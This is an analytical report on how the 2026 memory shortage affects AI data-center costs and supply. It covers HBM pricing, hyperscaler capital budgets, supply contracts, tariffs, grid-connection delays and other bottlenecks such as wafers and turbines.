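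### Do these savings reduce demand for memory?

If AI use stayed the same, more efficient models would reduce the number of memory chips needed. DeepSeek provides some evidence of this. In September 2026, it began sending requests for V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, to V4.1-Flash, which has about a third as many in its main network. Those requests then need less memory for weights and cache. But DeepSeek plans to redirect them only until it launches V4.1-Pro.

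Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers use up any HBM that becomes available by building larger models and allowing longer conversations. MiniMax's and DeepSeek's models fit this pattern. MiniMax's grew from 230 billion weights in M2.5 to about 428 billion in M3 and 2.74 trillion in M4, all in 2026, and the maximum conversation length rose about fivefold between M2.5 and M4. DeepSeek's main network doubled in size.

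Lower prices may also encourage people to use AI more. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's off-peak price per million input tokens is $0.15 for new text but only $0.003 for cached text. If an agent rereads 500,000 cached tokens 100 times, this costs $0.15, compared with $7.50 at the full rate. At that price, people can afford to run agents for much longer and with much more text.

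Whether total demand falls depends on how strongly use responds to price. If each conversation needs a quarter of the cache, use has to grow fourfold to bring the total cache back to its previous size. That is more likely if the price also falls to a quarter. But the price includes computation, electricity and the memory for weights, so a smaller cache alone will usually reduce it by less. If the price only halves, use would have to respond very strongly to grow fourfold. 理財周刊 leaves open whether the growth of AI use and agents will offset the savings, and none of these sources measures how much use has grown because of the savings.

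While memory is scarce, buyers will probably use the memory they save to serve more people before they order less. Nvidia, for example, is so short of low-power DRAM for 2027 that it could use memory considerably more efficiently and still want everything its suppliers could deliver. A company that runs a fixed number of tasks on its own servers has more reason to buy less.

DeepSeek and MiniMax also have a reason to save HBM that most American companies don't. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that US export rules banned shipments of separate HBM stacks to China and restricted chips that contain them. MiniMax designed M4 to run on Chinese accelerators, including Huawei's. The HBM that Chinese companies save may do little for buyers elsewhere, because much of it would have come from a separate, more limited supply. The methods could have a larger effect if American developers adopt them,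 and DeepSeek has published its design and weights.

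## How much does dearer memory add to the cost of a data center, and who gets supplied first?

Microsoft estimates that higher component prices have added about 15% to its planned capital spending for 2026. Memory probably accounts for most of the increase, although Microsoft hasn't said so. The largest buyers have responded by raising their budgets and signing multi-year supply contracts. Companies that can't do the same pay more and compete for what is left.

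### What a fixed budget buys

A shortage can slow construction even if every part is available, because a fixed budget buys fewer servers at higher prices. If memory makes up a share *s* of spending and its price rises by a factor of *k*, the cost of the same purchases is multiplied by

1 + *s*(*k* − 1).

If memory is 30% of spending and its price doubles, the same purchases cost 1.3 times as much. An owner who can't raise the budget can afford 77% of the original plan.

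The loss of servers can be larger than that, because owners pay for much of the building before they buy the equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Google as saying that 65% of its third-quarter infrastructure investment went to servers and networking and 35% to data centers. Suppose an owner splits a budget of 100 the same way, and memory makes up 30 of the 65 for equipment. If memory doubles in price after the building is paid for, the planned equipment costs 95, and the remaining 65 buys only 68% of it. The building could open on time with about a third fewer servers than planned.

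### Capital budgets in 2026

Hyperscalers don't publish memory's share of their spending, but Microsoft's figures allow a rough estimate. On its April earnings call, Microsoft said it expected to invest about $190 billion in calendar year 2026, including about $25 billion because of higher component prices.

If the whole $25 billion increase came from memory and Microsoft's memory prices tripled, the company would be spending $37.5 billion on memory, or 20% of its budget. The share would be 26% if prices doubled and 16% if they rose fivefold. In July, Microsoft said that about two thirds of its latest quarter's capital spending was for short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs. If the same split applies to the whole budget, 20% of the budget is about 30% of spending on short-lived assets. These shares are too high if processors or other parts account for some of the $25 billion.

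In April, Meta (2026) raised its 2026 capital-spending forecast from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion, citing higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, extra data-center costs for future capacity. Since prices were the larger factor, they account for $5–10 billion of the increase, or 4% to 8% of the midpoint of the January range. That is less than at Microsoft, possibly because Meta's January forecast already allowed for some price increases.

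Fitzgerald tracks how four hyperscalers' forecasts of their 2026 capital spending changed over the year, shown here in billions of dollars.

| Date of forecast | Amazon | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | Over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) |
| July | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 |
| October | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 |

Microsoft said its investment plans hadn't changed, although its budget appears to have shrunk by $15 billion between April and July. It had extended the assumed life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years, which moves some leases into an accounting category excluded from capital spending. Fitzgerald attributes the further $5 billion cut in October to other companies delivering capacity late, and doesn't mention memory as a cause.

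The four companies' combined spending is more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). Some of that growth pays for higher prices rather than more computing power. If higher component prices made up the same share of spending at all four companies as at Microsoft, they would account for about $95 billion. Meta's smaller increase suggests the true figure is lower.

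None of the four has said it cut its plans because of memory prices, but they have less cash to absorb further increases. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion, according to Fitzgerald. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Borrowing can cover the gap for a while, and Meta raised $24.9 billion of long-term debt in the second quarter. Fitzgerald expects the four to spend about $1 trillion in 2027.

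### The memory bill for one rack

Nvidia doesn't publish what it pays for memory, so the memory cost of a Vera Rubin rack must be estimated. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) cites a Korea Economic Daily report that a 36 GB stack of HBM4 could rise from $600 in 2026 to $1,300 in 2027. At those prices, the rack's 576 stacks would cost about $346,000 in 2026 and $749,000 in 2027. The previous rack, the GB300, has the same amount of HBM but uses the older HBM3E. If HBM4 costs nearly twice as much as HBM3E, a scenario Fubon Research considered, the GB300 rack's HBM costs about $180,000.

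For CPU memory, the table uses Counterpoint's average price for all DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, which works out to $15.20 per gigabyte, compared with about $2 before the boom.

| Rack | HBM | CPU memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, 18 TB of CPU memory at the old price | $0.18 million | $0.04 million | $0.22 million |
| GB300, CPU memory at the 2026 price | $0.18 million | $0.28 million | $0.46 million |
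| Vera Rubin, 54 TB of CPU memory | $0.35 million | $0.84 million | $1.19 million |
| Vera Rubin, 27 TB of CPU memory | $0.35 million | $0.42 million | $0.77 million |
| Vera Rubin, 27 TB, with HBM4 at the projected 2027 price | $0.75 million | $0.42 million | $1.17 million |

By this estimate, the memory in a Vera Rubin rack with the smaller modules costs about three and a half times as much as the memory in a GB300 rack did before the boom. The figures for CPU memory are the least certain, because Nvidia buys in very large quantities under long contracts and may pay well below the average price.

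Halving the CPU memory saves about $420,000 per rack, more than all the rack's HBM costs in 2026.

### Who pays for the increase

Nvidia is absorbing some of the increase for now. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.9% in the quarter ending in October, and it expects 71–72% in the next one. 박 (2026) explains in *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화* that component costs have risen but Nvidia can't easily raise prices on orders it has already agreed. A fall to the middle of the expected range, 3.4 percentage points, would reduce gross profit by about $4.4 billion on the quarter's forecast revenue of $130 billion.

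Customers will pay more of the added memory cost in 2027. Nvidia plans to include higher component costs in the price of new orders and expects its margin to recover to 72–73% in its next fiscal year. TrendForce cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia will raise prices for its Vera Rubin and Grace Blackwell servers by more than 15% in early 2027. With a 15% increase, a fixed budget buys about 13% fewer servers.

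AMD has said it will split the increase in memory costs with its customers (이, 2026, *삼성·SK하이닉스, HBM 가격 협상력 확인…AMD "인상분 고객과 나눠 부담"*). At the prices in Hart's report, the 12 HBM4 stacks in an MI455X will cost $8,400 more in 2027, and the eight in a Rubin GPU will cost $5,600 more.

### The negotiations over 2027 HBM prices

Memory makers entered the talks over 2027 HBM prices in a strong position because they could earn more from server memory. Citing TrendForce, Zafar (2026) explains in *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* that if a buyer rejects a supplier's HBM price, the supplier can use the same production capacity for ordinary DRAM. That would also make HBM scarcer and push up its price. Li (2026), in *SK Hynix's HBM paradox*, also says the surge in DDR5 prices gives SK Hynix leverage.

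At $48 for a 16-gigabit chip, DDR5 sells for $24 per gigabyte, while HBM4 at $600 per stack sells for less than $17. HBM also needs at least three times as much silicon per gigabyte. At three to one, a wafer of DDR5 brings in about 4.3 times as much revenue as a wafer of HBM4. This comparison depends on Hart's price for HBM4, but DDR5 is also more profitable by other estimates. TrendForce cites a Korean report that HBM's profit margin is about 40 percentage points lower than DDR5's.

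Memory makers still have reasons to produce HBM, because they have already promised customers a year's supply and moving many more wafers to DDR5 would lower DDR5 prices. They may be able to get a higher price for HBM just by credibly threatening to move some wafers.

Forecasts of how much HBM prices will rise in 2027 vary widely. In July, *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) cited memory industry sources who said prices could more than double. In August, TrendForce relayed forecasts of more than 50% and about 79% for all HBM, while the Korea Economic Daily's October figure of 121% was for HBM4 alone. Some of the difference may therefore come from which products each forecast covers.

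On October 28, SK Hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, said that the company had agreed 2027 HBM volumes and prices with its main customers, and that the terms fully reflected HBM4's higher value, as 박 (2026) reported in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*. The company hasn't published the prices. Kim expects the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM to narrow significantly.

That statement would be consistent with the HBM4 price doubling. At $1,300 per stack, HBM4 costs $36 per gigabyte. A wafer of DDR5 at its September price still brings in about twice as much revenue as a wafer of HBM4 at that price, so suppliers would have some reason to favor server memory in 2027.

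SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter, a margin of 80%. A margin that high means that most of the price of its memory comes from scarcity rather than production costs, even though HBM is difficult to make.

### Long-term contracts and prepayments

Memory makers first supply customers who have long-term contracts, then sell what remains. A contract reserves volume for the buyer, often for several years, and gives the supplier more confidence to invest in new capacity. SK Hynix's contracts now include deposits and other guarantees that customers will buy what they ordered. These terms protect it from a repeat of the 2022–2023 slump.

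Nvidia's commitments to buy components and production capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to 박's November report. Nvidia named multi-year memory contracts as a main reason. The total also includes other parts and manufacturing capacity, so the $111 billion increase doesn't measure memory purchases alone.

Nvidia's largest reported memory deal is its $500 billion partnership with SK Group, the parent of SK Hynix. 권 describes it as strategic cooperation and reports that SK Hynix plans to double its memory capacity within five years. The $500 billion is probably not a firm order for memory. It exceeds all the supply commitments Nvidia reported at the end of October, more than two months after the partnership was announced, by $110 billion, so at least that much cannot be a binding purchase by Nvidia.

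Hyperscalers have made even larger commitments. *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) put Google's share at $811 billion in August. It had reached $924 billion by the end of September, according to the Google statement that Fitzgerald quotes. Google said its agreements cover infrastructure capacity, inventory, leases and energy, so memory is only part of the total.

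AI developers are also dealing directly with memory makers. In 2025, OpenAI signed agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix to work toward 900,000 DRAM wafers a month for its Stargate data centers, according to Parekh (2026) in the technology newsletter *AI*. OpenAI has not received that many wafers; the figure is a target for future production.

Long-term contracts shift the shortage onto buyers who don't have them. Suppose buyers want 120 units of memory and suppliers can make 100. If everyone took an equal cut, each buyer would get 83% of what it wanted. If contracts reserve 50 units for some buyers, the others want 70 units but can get only 50, or 71%. TrendForce estimates that long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half of all purchases, which suggests that reserving 50 units is realistic.

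Buyers with contracts may still get less memory than they want. Even Nvidia could expect only about 60% of the low-power DRAM it needed for 2027.

Long commitments also carry a risk for the buyer. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told analysts in July that if demand for AI fell, the company could slow its purchases of CPUs and GPUs, which make up most of its spending. A company that has paid deposits on several years of memory has less freedom to cut back.

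### Buyers left short

Smaller cloud companies and ordinary businesses are in a weaker position because they usually buy complete servers. They depend on the server maker's memory supply and pay whatever price increases it passes on, which have reached 45% on orders already signed. Small cloud companies also can't easily match the deposits or multi-year purchase commitments that hyperscalers offer.

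Buyers without contracts may have to pay spot prices. In late November, the spot price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip was 55% above its October contract price.

Device makers face the same problem. Parekh writes that memory has gone from about 5% of a gadget's component cost to 40% or even 60%, and calls this close to an existential crisis for smaller technology companies. The 40% and 60% figures look too high for a typical device. If memory was 5% of the component cost and its price rose sixfold, it would now be 24% of the cost. To reach 40%, its price would have to rise nearly thirteenfold. The higher figures are more plausible for products that already contained a lot of memory.

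Large device makers can pass on some of the cost. Parekh reports that Apple raised the price of the iPhone 18 Pro by $100 and Meta raised that of its Ray-Ban glasses by $70.

In June, an industry coalition asked the Trump administration for urgent action, warning that AI data centers' demand for memory could raise prices in the automotive, medical and telecommunications sectors (Uko, 2026, *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action*). These industries often use older types of DRAM, which the large makers treat as a low priority. A car or medical device may need only a little memory, but the manufacturer can't ship it without that memory and may need to test any replacement for safety.

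### Tariffs and other government measures

The US government doesn't appear to have ordered memory makers to reserve supply for these industries. It has instead threatened tariffs to press Samsung and SK Hynix to build factories in the United States. No memory-specific tariff appears to have taken effect by early December 2026.

In July, the government left the two companies' main memory products out of a 12.5% tariff related to forced labor but continued a separate investigation into excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies, including South Korea (김, 2026, *12.5% 강제노동 관세 피한 반도체…다음 관문은 美 과잉생산 조사*). In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned both companies that they could face tariffs unless they expanded production in the United States (The Korea Daily, 2026, *US semiconductor tariffs*). He also suggested that companies investing there could get a reprieve, Parekh reports.

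On December 3, the US Trade Representative found in the investigation that South Korea's policies on manufacturing capacity were unreasonable and proposed additional duties of up to 25% on Korean products, subject to exemptions and existing trade commitments. Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, reports that the notice also described the memory industry as too concentrated, with two Korean companies holding more than 70% of the DRAM market. The next day, President Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry, on companies that don't build US production facilities.

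Tariffs would make memory more expensive for American data centers in the short term. If memory is 20% of an owner's spending and two thirds of it comes from South Korea, a 25% duty passed on in full would add about 3% to the total. Memory makers with margins as high as SK Hynix's could absorb the duty, but they have little reason to while customers have so few alternatives. The effect on AI chips would depend on the exemptions, because much of their HBM goes to TSMC for packaging before it reaches the United States.

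American buyers can't avoid a tariff by switching to domestic memory. According to a Wall Street Journal article that Parekh summarizes, the country's only commercial memory factory is Micron's plant in Virginia, which makes older types of chips for cars, aerospace, defense and industry. In the same article, a fellow at the Korea Economic Institute of America calls semiconductor tariffs self-defeating. Tariffs could encourage companies to build more factories in the United States, but those factories would open too late to ease the shortage in 2026 or 2027.

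US restrictions on China have already complicated this policy. SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm dropped plans for two factories in New York, worth about $45 billion, after SK Hynix struggled to get US permission to send more equipment to its plant in Dalian, China. Lee reports that SK Hynix had expected revenue from flash memory to help pay for the New York project. Both sites are for flash rather than DRAM, so the decision doesn't reduce the planned supply of memory for GPUs.

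A patent dispute could restrict imports sooner than a tariff would. In July, at the request of Netlist, a small California company, a US trade agency opened an investigation that could lead to a ban on imports of DDR5 server memory and HBM (Hsiao, 2026, *As Trump pushes chips onshore*). A tariff raises the price of imported memory, but a ban would stop data centers from getting the affected products. The investigation doesn't mean a ban is likely, and the companies could settle or license the patents.

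## Do grid connections and other shortages hold back data centers more than memory does?

For data centers still being planned, the grid connection is usually a bigger obstacle than memory. Getting connected can take seven years or more in the busiest parts of the United States, while the wait for high-end memory is one to two years. Sites that already have power are more likely to be limited by a shortage of chips, and memory is only one of the types in short supply.

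### The smallest input sets the limit

A data center needs power, a building, processors and memory at the same time. If each input is enough to run a certain number of megawatts (MW) of servers, then

working capacity = the smallest of (power, building, processors, memory).

The input in shortest supply limits how much of a data center can run. For example, a hypothetical finished site with 100 MW connected, servers for 80 MW, and memory for only 60 MW of those servers can run 60 MW.

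| Change | Power | Servers | Memory | Working capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 MW | 80 MW | 60 MW | 60 MW |
| 50 MW more power | 150 MW | 80 MW | 60 MW | 60 MW |
| Memory for 20 MW more | 100 MW | 80 MW | 80 MW | 80 MW |
| Memory for 40 MW more | 100 MW | 80 MW | 100 MW | 80 MW |
| Only 40 MW of power granted | 40 MW | 80 MW | 60 MW | 40 MW |

This site can't use extra power, or extra memory once every server has enough. The case in the last row can happen in practice. Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, may grant all the power a project requests, grant part of it, or make the project wait for a later round, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026).

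The model treats the amount of memory per server as fixed, but owners can change it. With a quarter less memory in each server, the memory for 60 MW would be enough for all 80 MW. Nvidia made a similar choice when it halved the CPU memory in its Vera Rubin racks.

### When delays overlap and when they add up

Suppose the site's grid connection was due in January 2027 but slips by a year, and the missing memory arrives in September 2027. If the power had come on time, the memory shortage would have limited the site to 60 MW instead of 80 MW for eight months. With the late connection, the site runs nothing until January 2028, when it starts at 80 MW. The memory shortage causes no further loss because the memory arrives while the site is waiting for power.

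Delays add up when one step can't start until another has finished. If the grid connection is 12 months late, and the owner waits for it before ordering servers that take eight months to arrive, the site opens 20 months late. Ordering the servers early avoids the extra eight months, but the owner risks paying for servers that sit without power while newer ones come out.

### Waiting for the grid

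New grid infrastructure takes 5 to 15 years to plan and build, while a data center takes one to three, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, has some of the longest waits. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* gives an average of seven years for a 100 MW connection. SemiAnalysis's *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the wait at 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas.

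Waits for grid connections matter most for projects that apply now. A Virginia site that applied in 2019 could be connected in 2026 but short of servers, while a neighboring site that applied in 2024 still has years to wait.

In June, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was tracking requests for more than 438 gigawatts (GW) from large electricity users, nearly 89% of it from data centers. The grid's record peak is 91.1 GW, set on July 22, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). The requests total almost five times that record.

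ERCOT used to study these projects one at a time and now studies them in batches. It had planned to tell the first group in April 2027 how much power each project would get, according to LLI Radar's *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process*, part of an unofficial tracker of Texas grid data. But on August 3, Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT to verify data-center projects before moving any of them forward, according to ERCOT's *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026). Utility Dive reported that ERCOT aimed to report on its audit by December 10 and didn't yet know how much the pause would delay the study.

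Some large power users in Texas have permission to connect but aren't using all the power approved for them. By March 2026, ERCOT had approved large users to draw 9.0 GW but had seen only 3.9 GW in operation, according to LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*. Something other than approval was holding back the rest, possibly missing servers, but the figures also include factories and crypto mines, and data centers fill up gradually. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* notes that data centers often request larger connections than they need at first.

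Other countries have similar problems. Dublin has paused new connection requests until 2028, according to BusinessGhana's *Data centers now attract more investment than finding new oil supplies*. In Britain, 140 proposed data centers could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

Power plants and data centers wait in separate queues to connect to the grid, though people sometimes confuse the two. At the end of 2025, more than 2,060 GW of US power plants and batteries were seeking a connection, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures quoted by Quartz (2026). Most will never be built, but delays to the rest leave less electricity for data centers. In Virginia, 20 plants with a combined 4,100 MW can't connect until 2030 or later, although they could be ready within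 18 months (NRDC's *Unlocking the Grid*, 2026). There has been some relief in PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and 12 other states, where more than 50 GW of solar, wind and batteries can now connect, according to Canary Media's *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power*.

*US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) projects that by 2027 the US grid as a whole will have too little capacity to cover peak demand and required reserves. It estimates that the country adds barely 15 GW of dependable supply a year, while new data centers alone need 21 GW in 2026. It also describes utilities that promise power for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because they can't get transformers and high-voltage breakers in time.

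### Turbines, transformers and on-site power

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection increasingly plan to generate their own electricity, usually from natural gas, but they then have to wait for equipment. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the IEA report, gives lead times of about five years for gas turbines and two to three years for transformers. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA.

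Electrical equipment is also hard to get. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold the output of their main equipment lines three to four years ahead. Suppliers quote lead times of three to five years for one component of a large transformer, which can hold up the whole machine. Buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10% to 15% in advance to hold their place, which favors cash-rich companies, as deposits do in the memory market.

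Forecasts of on-site power differ widely. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect it to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028, and expect the equipment market to exceed 50 GW a year by 2029. They argue that newer suppliers, such as the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy, have made the turbine shortage much easier to overcome than many feared. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power for data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States.

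The two forecasts don't measure exactly the same thing, since a site without a grid connection needs spare generators. The IEA estimates that such a site must build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. Even at 70%, 27 GW of demand would require about 46 GW of generators, less than SemiAnalysis expects the market to reach in a single year.

Construction so far fits the IEA's caution better than the outlook from SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of this market. Developers have proposed 70 GW of on-site power but are building only 5.6 GW, or 8%, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. However, a boom that begins in 2028 wouldn't show up in construction figures yet.

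### Projects delayed by power and construction

The clearest public example of a power delay is a campus in New Mexico that the developer STACK Infrastructure is building for Oracle. In June, Oracle still expected to deliver it to its customer in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect delivery in 2029.

The campus was supposed to run on its own gas turbines. State regulators found that the turbines could emit more pollution than the permits would allow, so Oracle switched to fuel cells in April. The fuel cells still need gas, and the site has no pipeline. New Mexico refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators began a full review of the route. More servers or memory wouldn't help this site open sooner.

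Other delays had more ordinary causes. The cloud company Nebius and its developer planned to finish the first 50 MW of a New Jersey data center in four months. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it took 10 or 11. The work ran late because suppliers delivered equipment late and installing the cooling and electrical systems took longer than constructing the building. Weather, permits and design changes for Nvidia's GB200 racks contributed to delays at a Core Scientific campus in Denton, Texas.

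Knuhtsen and colleagues don't list memory as a cause of any of these delays. This is limited evidence about 2026, because the problems in New Jersey and Denton mostly date from 2025, before memory became very scarce.

Analysts disagree about how common delays are. In April, Bloomberg cited an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that only about 5 GW of the 12 GW due in the United States in 2026 was under construction. The Register reported that the investment bank Jefferies counted 12 GW of 24 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that such counts include speculative projects that were never likely to open in 2026, and that two hyperscalers alone have more than 5 GW under construction. Their own forecast for the end of 2026 changed in the six months to June by only about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for those they rent.

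Whichever count is right, a memory shortage is unlikely to explain why a building site is empty, since servers arrive near the end of construction. But SemiAnalysis's steady forecast doesn't rule out a memory problem, because a building can open on time without enough servers to fill it.

### Local opposition

Opposition from residents mostly affects projects at an early stage. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed temporary bans on new data centers, and at least four Indiana counties had adopted their own, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. They found that those counties had no data centers, only early plans for them. Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it. The ban would have had little immediate effect because less than 5 MW of data-center capacity was planned in the state.

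Opposition also threatens even high-profile projects backed by big technology companies, as do shortages of skilled labor and equipment, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026). Organized opponents slowed every step of the Oracle campus in New Mexico, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. S&P Global reported in January that Virginia residents polled overwhelmingly blame data centers for rising electricity costs and want state lawmakers to do more to manage their growth.

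Developers often respond to local opposition by moving a project elsewhere. But moving can mean applying for a new grid connection, so a local ban can add years to a project even if the developer quickly finds another site.

### Processors, packaging and chipmaking tools

Almost every leading AI chip of 2026 depends on TSMC's N3 family of manufacturing processes, including Nvidia's Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3. In March, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) named N3 wafers in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* as one of the biggest limits on AI computing, if not the biggest, with memory next. They expected AI to take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

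Expensive memory may slightly ease the shortage of N3 wafers. Phones also use these wafers, and higher memory prices make phones more expensive and reduce sales. Chiam and colleagues estimate that if phone makers gave up a quarter of their N3 wafers for 2026, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. But those GPUs would need 5.6 million stacks of HBM4, enough to build 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month for nearly ten months. Without the extra HBM, Nvidia couldn't ship the additional GPUs.

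Advanced packaging was an earlier bottleneck. By March, Chiam and colleagues described packaging capacity as tight but easing, partly because companies other than TSMC, including Amkor and Intel, can do some of the work. TSMC also has little reason to add more packaging capacity than its wafer supply can fill.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has blamed the wafer shortage on the companies that make chipmaking tools. In December, with the suppliers present, he made the complaint quoted in the title of Edser (2026), *'They did not give us enough tools'*. *'Remember his face'* (Shilov, 2026) identifies the suppliers as ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials. They also sell to memory makers, so a tool shortage could limit the supply of both processors and memory.

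Wei's explanation leaves out TSMC's own decisions. Chiam and colleagues note that the company's capital spending didn't exceed its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began. In March they gave a different reason for the shortage, saying TSMC had run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free factory floor where the tools stand. Both reasons could be true at different times, because new factory space is useful only once the tools arrive.

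Server CPUs are scarce too. Lip-Bu Tan said in September that Intel could meet only about half of demand. Insider Monkey's *Intel (INTC) Can Fill Only Half its CPU Orders* attributes the shortfall to AI's growing need for ordinary processors and a lack of parts such as substrates, and reports that Intel has asked customers to pay its suppliers in advance. This shortage mainly affects general-purpose servers. The Vera Rubin NVL72 doesn't need Intel CPUs, but its own CPUs compete with its GPUs for N3 wafers.

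### Who names which limit

Executives and analysts disagree about the main limit, and most of them have something to sell.

| Who | Main limit named | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|
| Lip-Bu Tan, Intel | Memory (February 2026), then capital (October) | CPUs |
| Hock Tan, Broadcom | Capital (October) | Custom AI chips and network chips |
| C.C. Wei, TSMC | Chipmaking tools (December) | Processor manufacturing and packaging |
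| Bloom Energy | Power (January) | Fuel cells for on-site power |
| SemiAnalysis | N3 wafers, then memory (March); power generation for grid-connected sites (June) | Forecasts of chips, data centers and energy |

The chip executives in the table all name something their own company doesn't sell, which directs attention away from their own output. Wei was more guarded in June, telling reporters that "we are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Bloom names the problem its product solves. Its survey, summarized in Energy Central's *The 2026 Data Center Power Report*, found that utilities expect to deliver power about two years later than hyperscalers want it. Hock Tan said access to capital "might be the biggest constraint" and expects the chip shortage to ease by 2028 or 2029 (Deutscher, 2026, *Intel, Broadcom CEOs flag AI industry challenges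 at financial event*).

Part of the disagreement is about timing. SemiAnalysis considers chips the main limit on computing in 2026 and expects the grid to become a tighter limit on new sites from 2027. In the longer run, its chief executive, Dylan Patel, expects the limit to be ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines rather than power, according to Kandek's (2026) notes on an interview with him, *Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh*.

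The IEA, which sells none of these products, listed memory and advanced packaging as bottlenecks alongside turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines in a June presentation, *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026). It didn't single out one as the main limit. The agency expects the HBM shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. At the average wait, a data center that applies for power in Northern Virginia today would be connected about six years after the end of 2027.

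### Orders for more than anyone can use

Shortages look larger than they are when buyers order more than they need. Suppose buyers need 100 units and suppliers can make 80, a shortfall of 20%. If buyers expect to receive only part of what they order, they may order 160. Suppliers can then fill only half of the orders, so the shortfall looks like 50% even though buyers still need only 100 units.

Queues for grid connections overstate how many data centers will be built, because a request costs little compared with a data center, and a developer can apply in several places and build in only one. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that 311 GW of the 410 GW in the Texas queue in April, about three quarters, was for data centers that are unlikely to be built. They report that speculative requests slowed after Texas began requiring a study fee of at least $100,000 and proof that the developer controls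 the site.

James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, also said that developers' speculation had inflated the queues, especially in Texas (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). His remark is more credible because it runs against the interest of Vistra, which benefits when investors expect high demand for electricity.

Chip orders may be inflated too. Intel can fill half of its CPU orders, but if those orders are a third larger than customers' needs, it is meeting two thirds of those needs. Cloud companies bought some of their memory in 2025 before they needed it. Deposits and multi-year contracts now make excess orders more expensive, but a company can still overestimate its own growth.

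Prices are a better guide to scarcity than the size of a queue, because buyers have to pay them. Memory buyers have paid several times the old price, and in March Chiam and colleagues found that GPU rental prices were still rising, even for models almost two generations old. Some memory may be in warehouses, unused, but rising rental prices suggest that customers want more computing power than is running. Developers' willingness to build spare generators and pay deposits is stronger evidence of a real grid shortage than 438 GW of connection requests.

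## How much AI computing can the expected memory supply support?

The HBM supply that analysts expect for 2026 is enough for at most about 14 million accelerators with 288 GB each. If supply grows as TrendForce forecasts, it would be enough in 2027 for 22 to 23 million of these accelerators, or 32 to 34 million with 192 GB each. Actual numbers will be lower because accelerators also need processors, packaging and other kinds of memory. New memory plants will add little supply before 2028. Estimates of the AI computing power sold show no clear slowdown since memory became scarce, but they end in mid-2026 and don't reflect cuts in memory per chip.

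### When the new plants open

The earliest of the new plants is SK Hynix's M15X in Cheongju, South Korea. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* reported in October 2025 that the company had opened it after two years of construction, was moving in equipment and would begin full-scale HBM production there in 2026. The plant starts small, at 10,000 wafers a month, according to *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends*, a May 2026 summary by the hardware blog Borecraft.

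| Plant | First output | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X, South Korea | 2026 | 10,000 DRAM wafers a month at first |
| Micron, Singapore | Early 2027 | HBM packaging, no wafers |
| Micron Idaho 1, United States | Mid-2027 | DRAM wafers |
| SK Hynix Yongin Y1, South Korea | Fourth quarter of 2027 | About 20,000 DRAM wafers a month at first |
| Samsung P5, South Korea | 2028 | Memory wafers |
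| Micron Idaho 2 and Hiroshima, Japan | Toward the end of 2028 | DRAM wafers |
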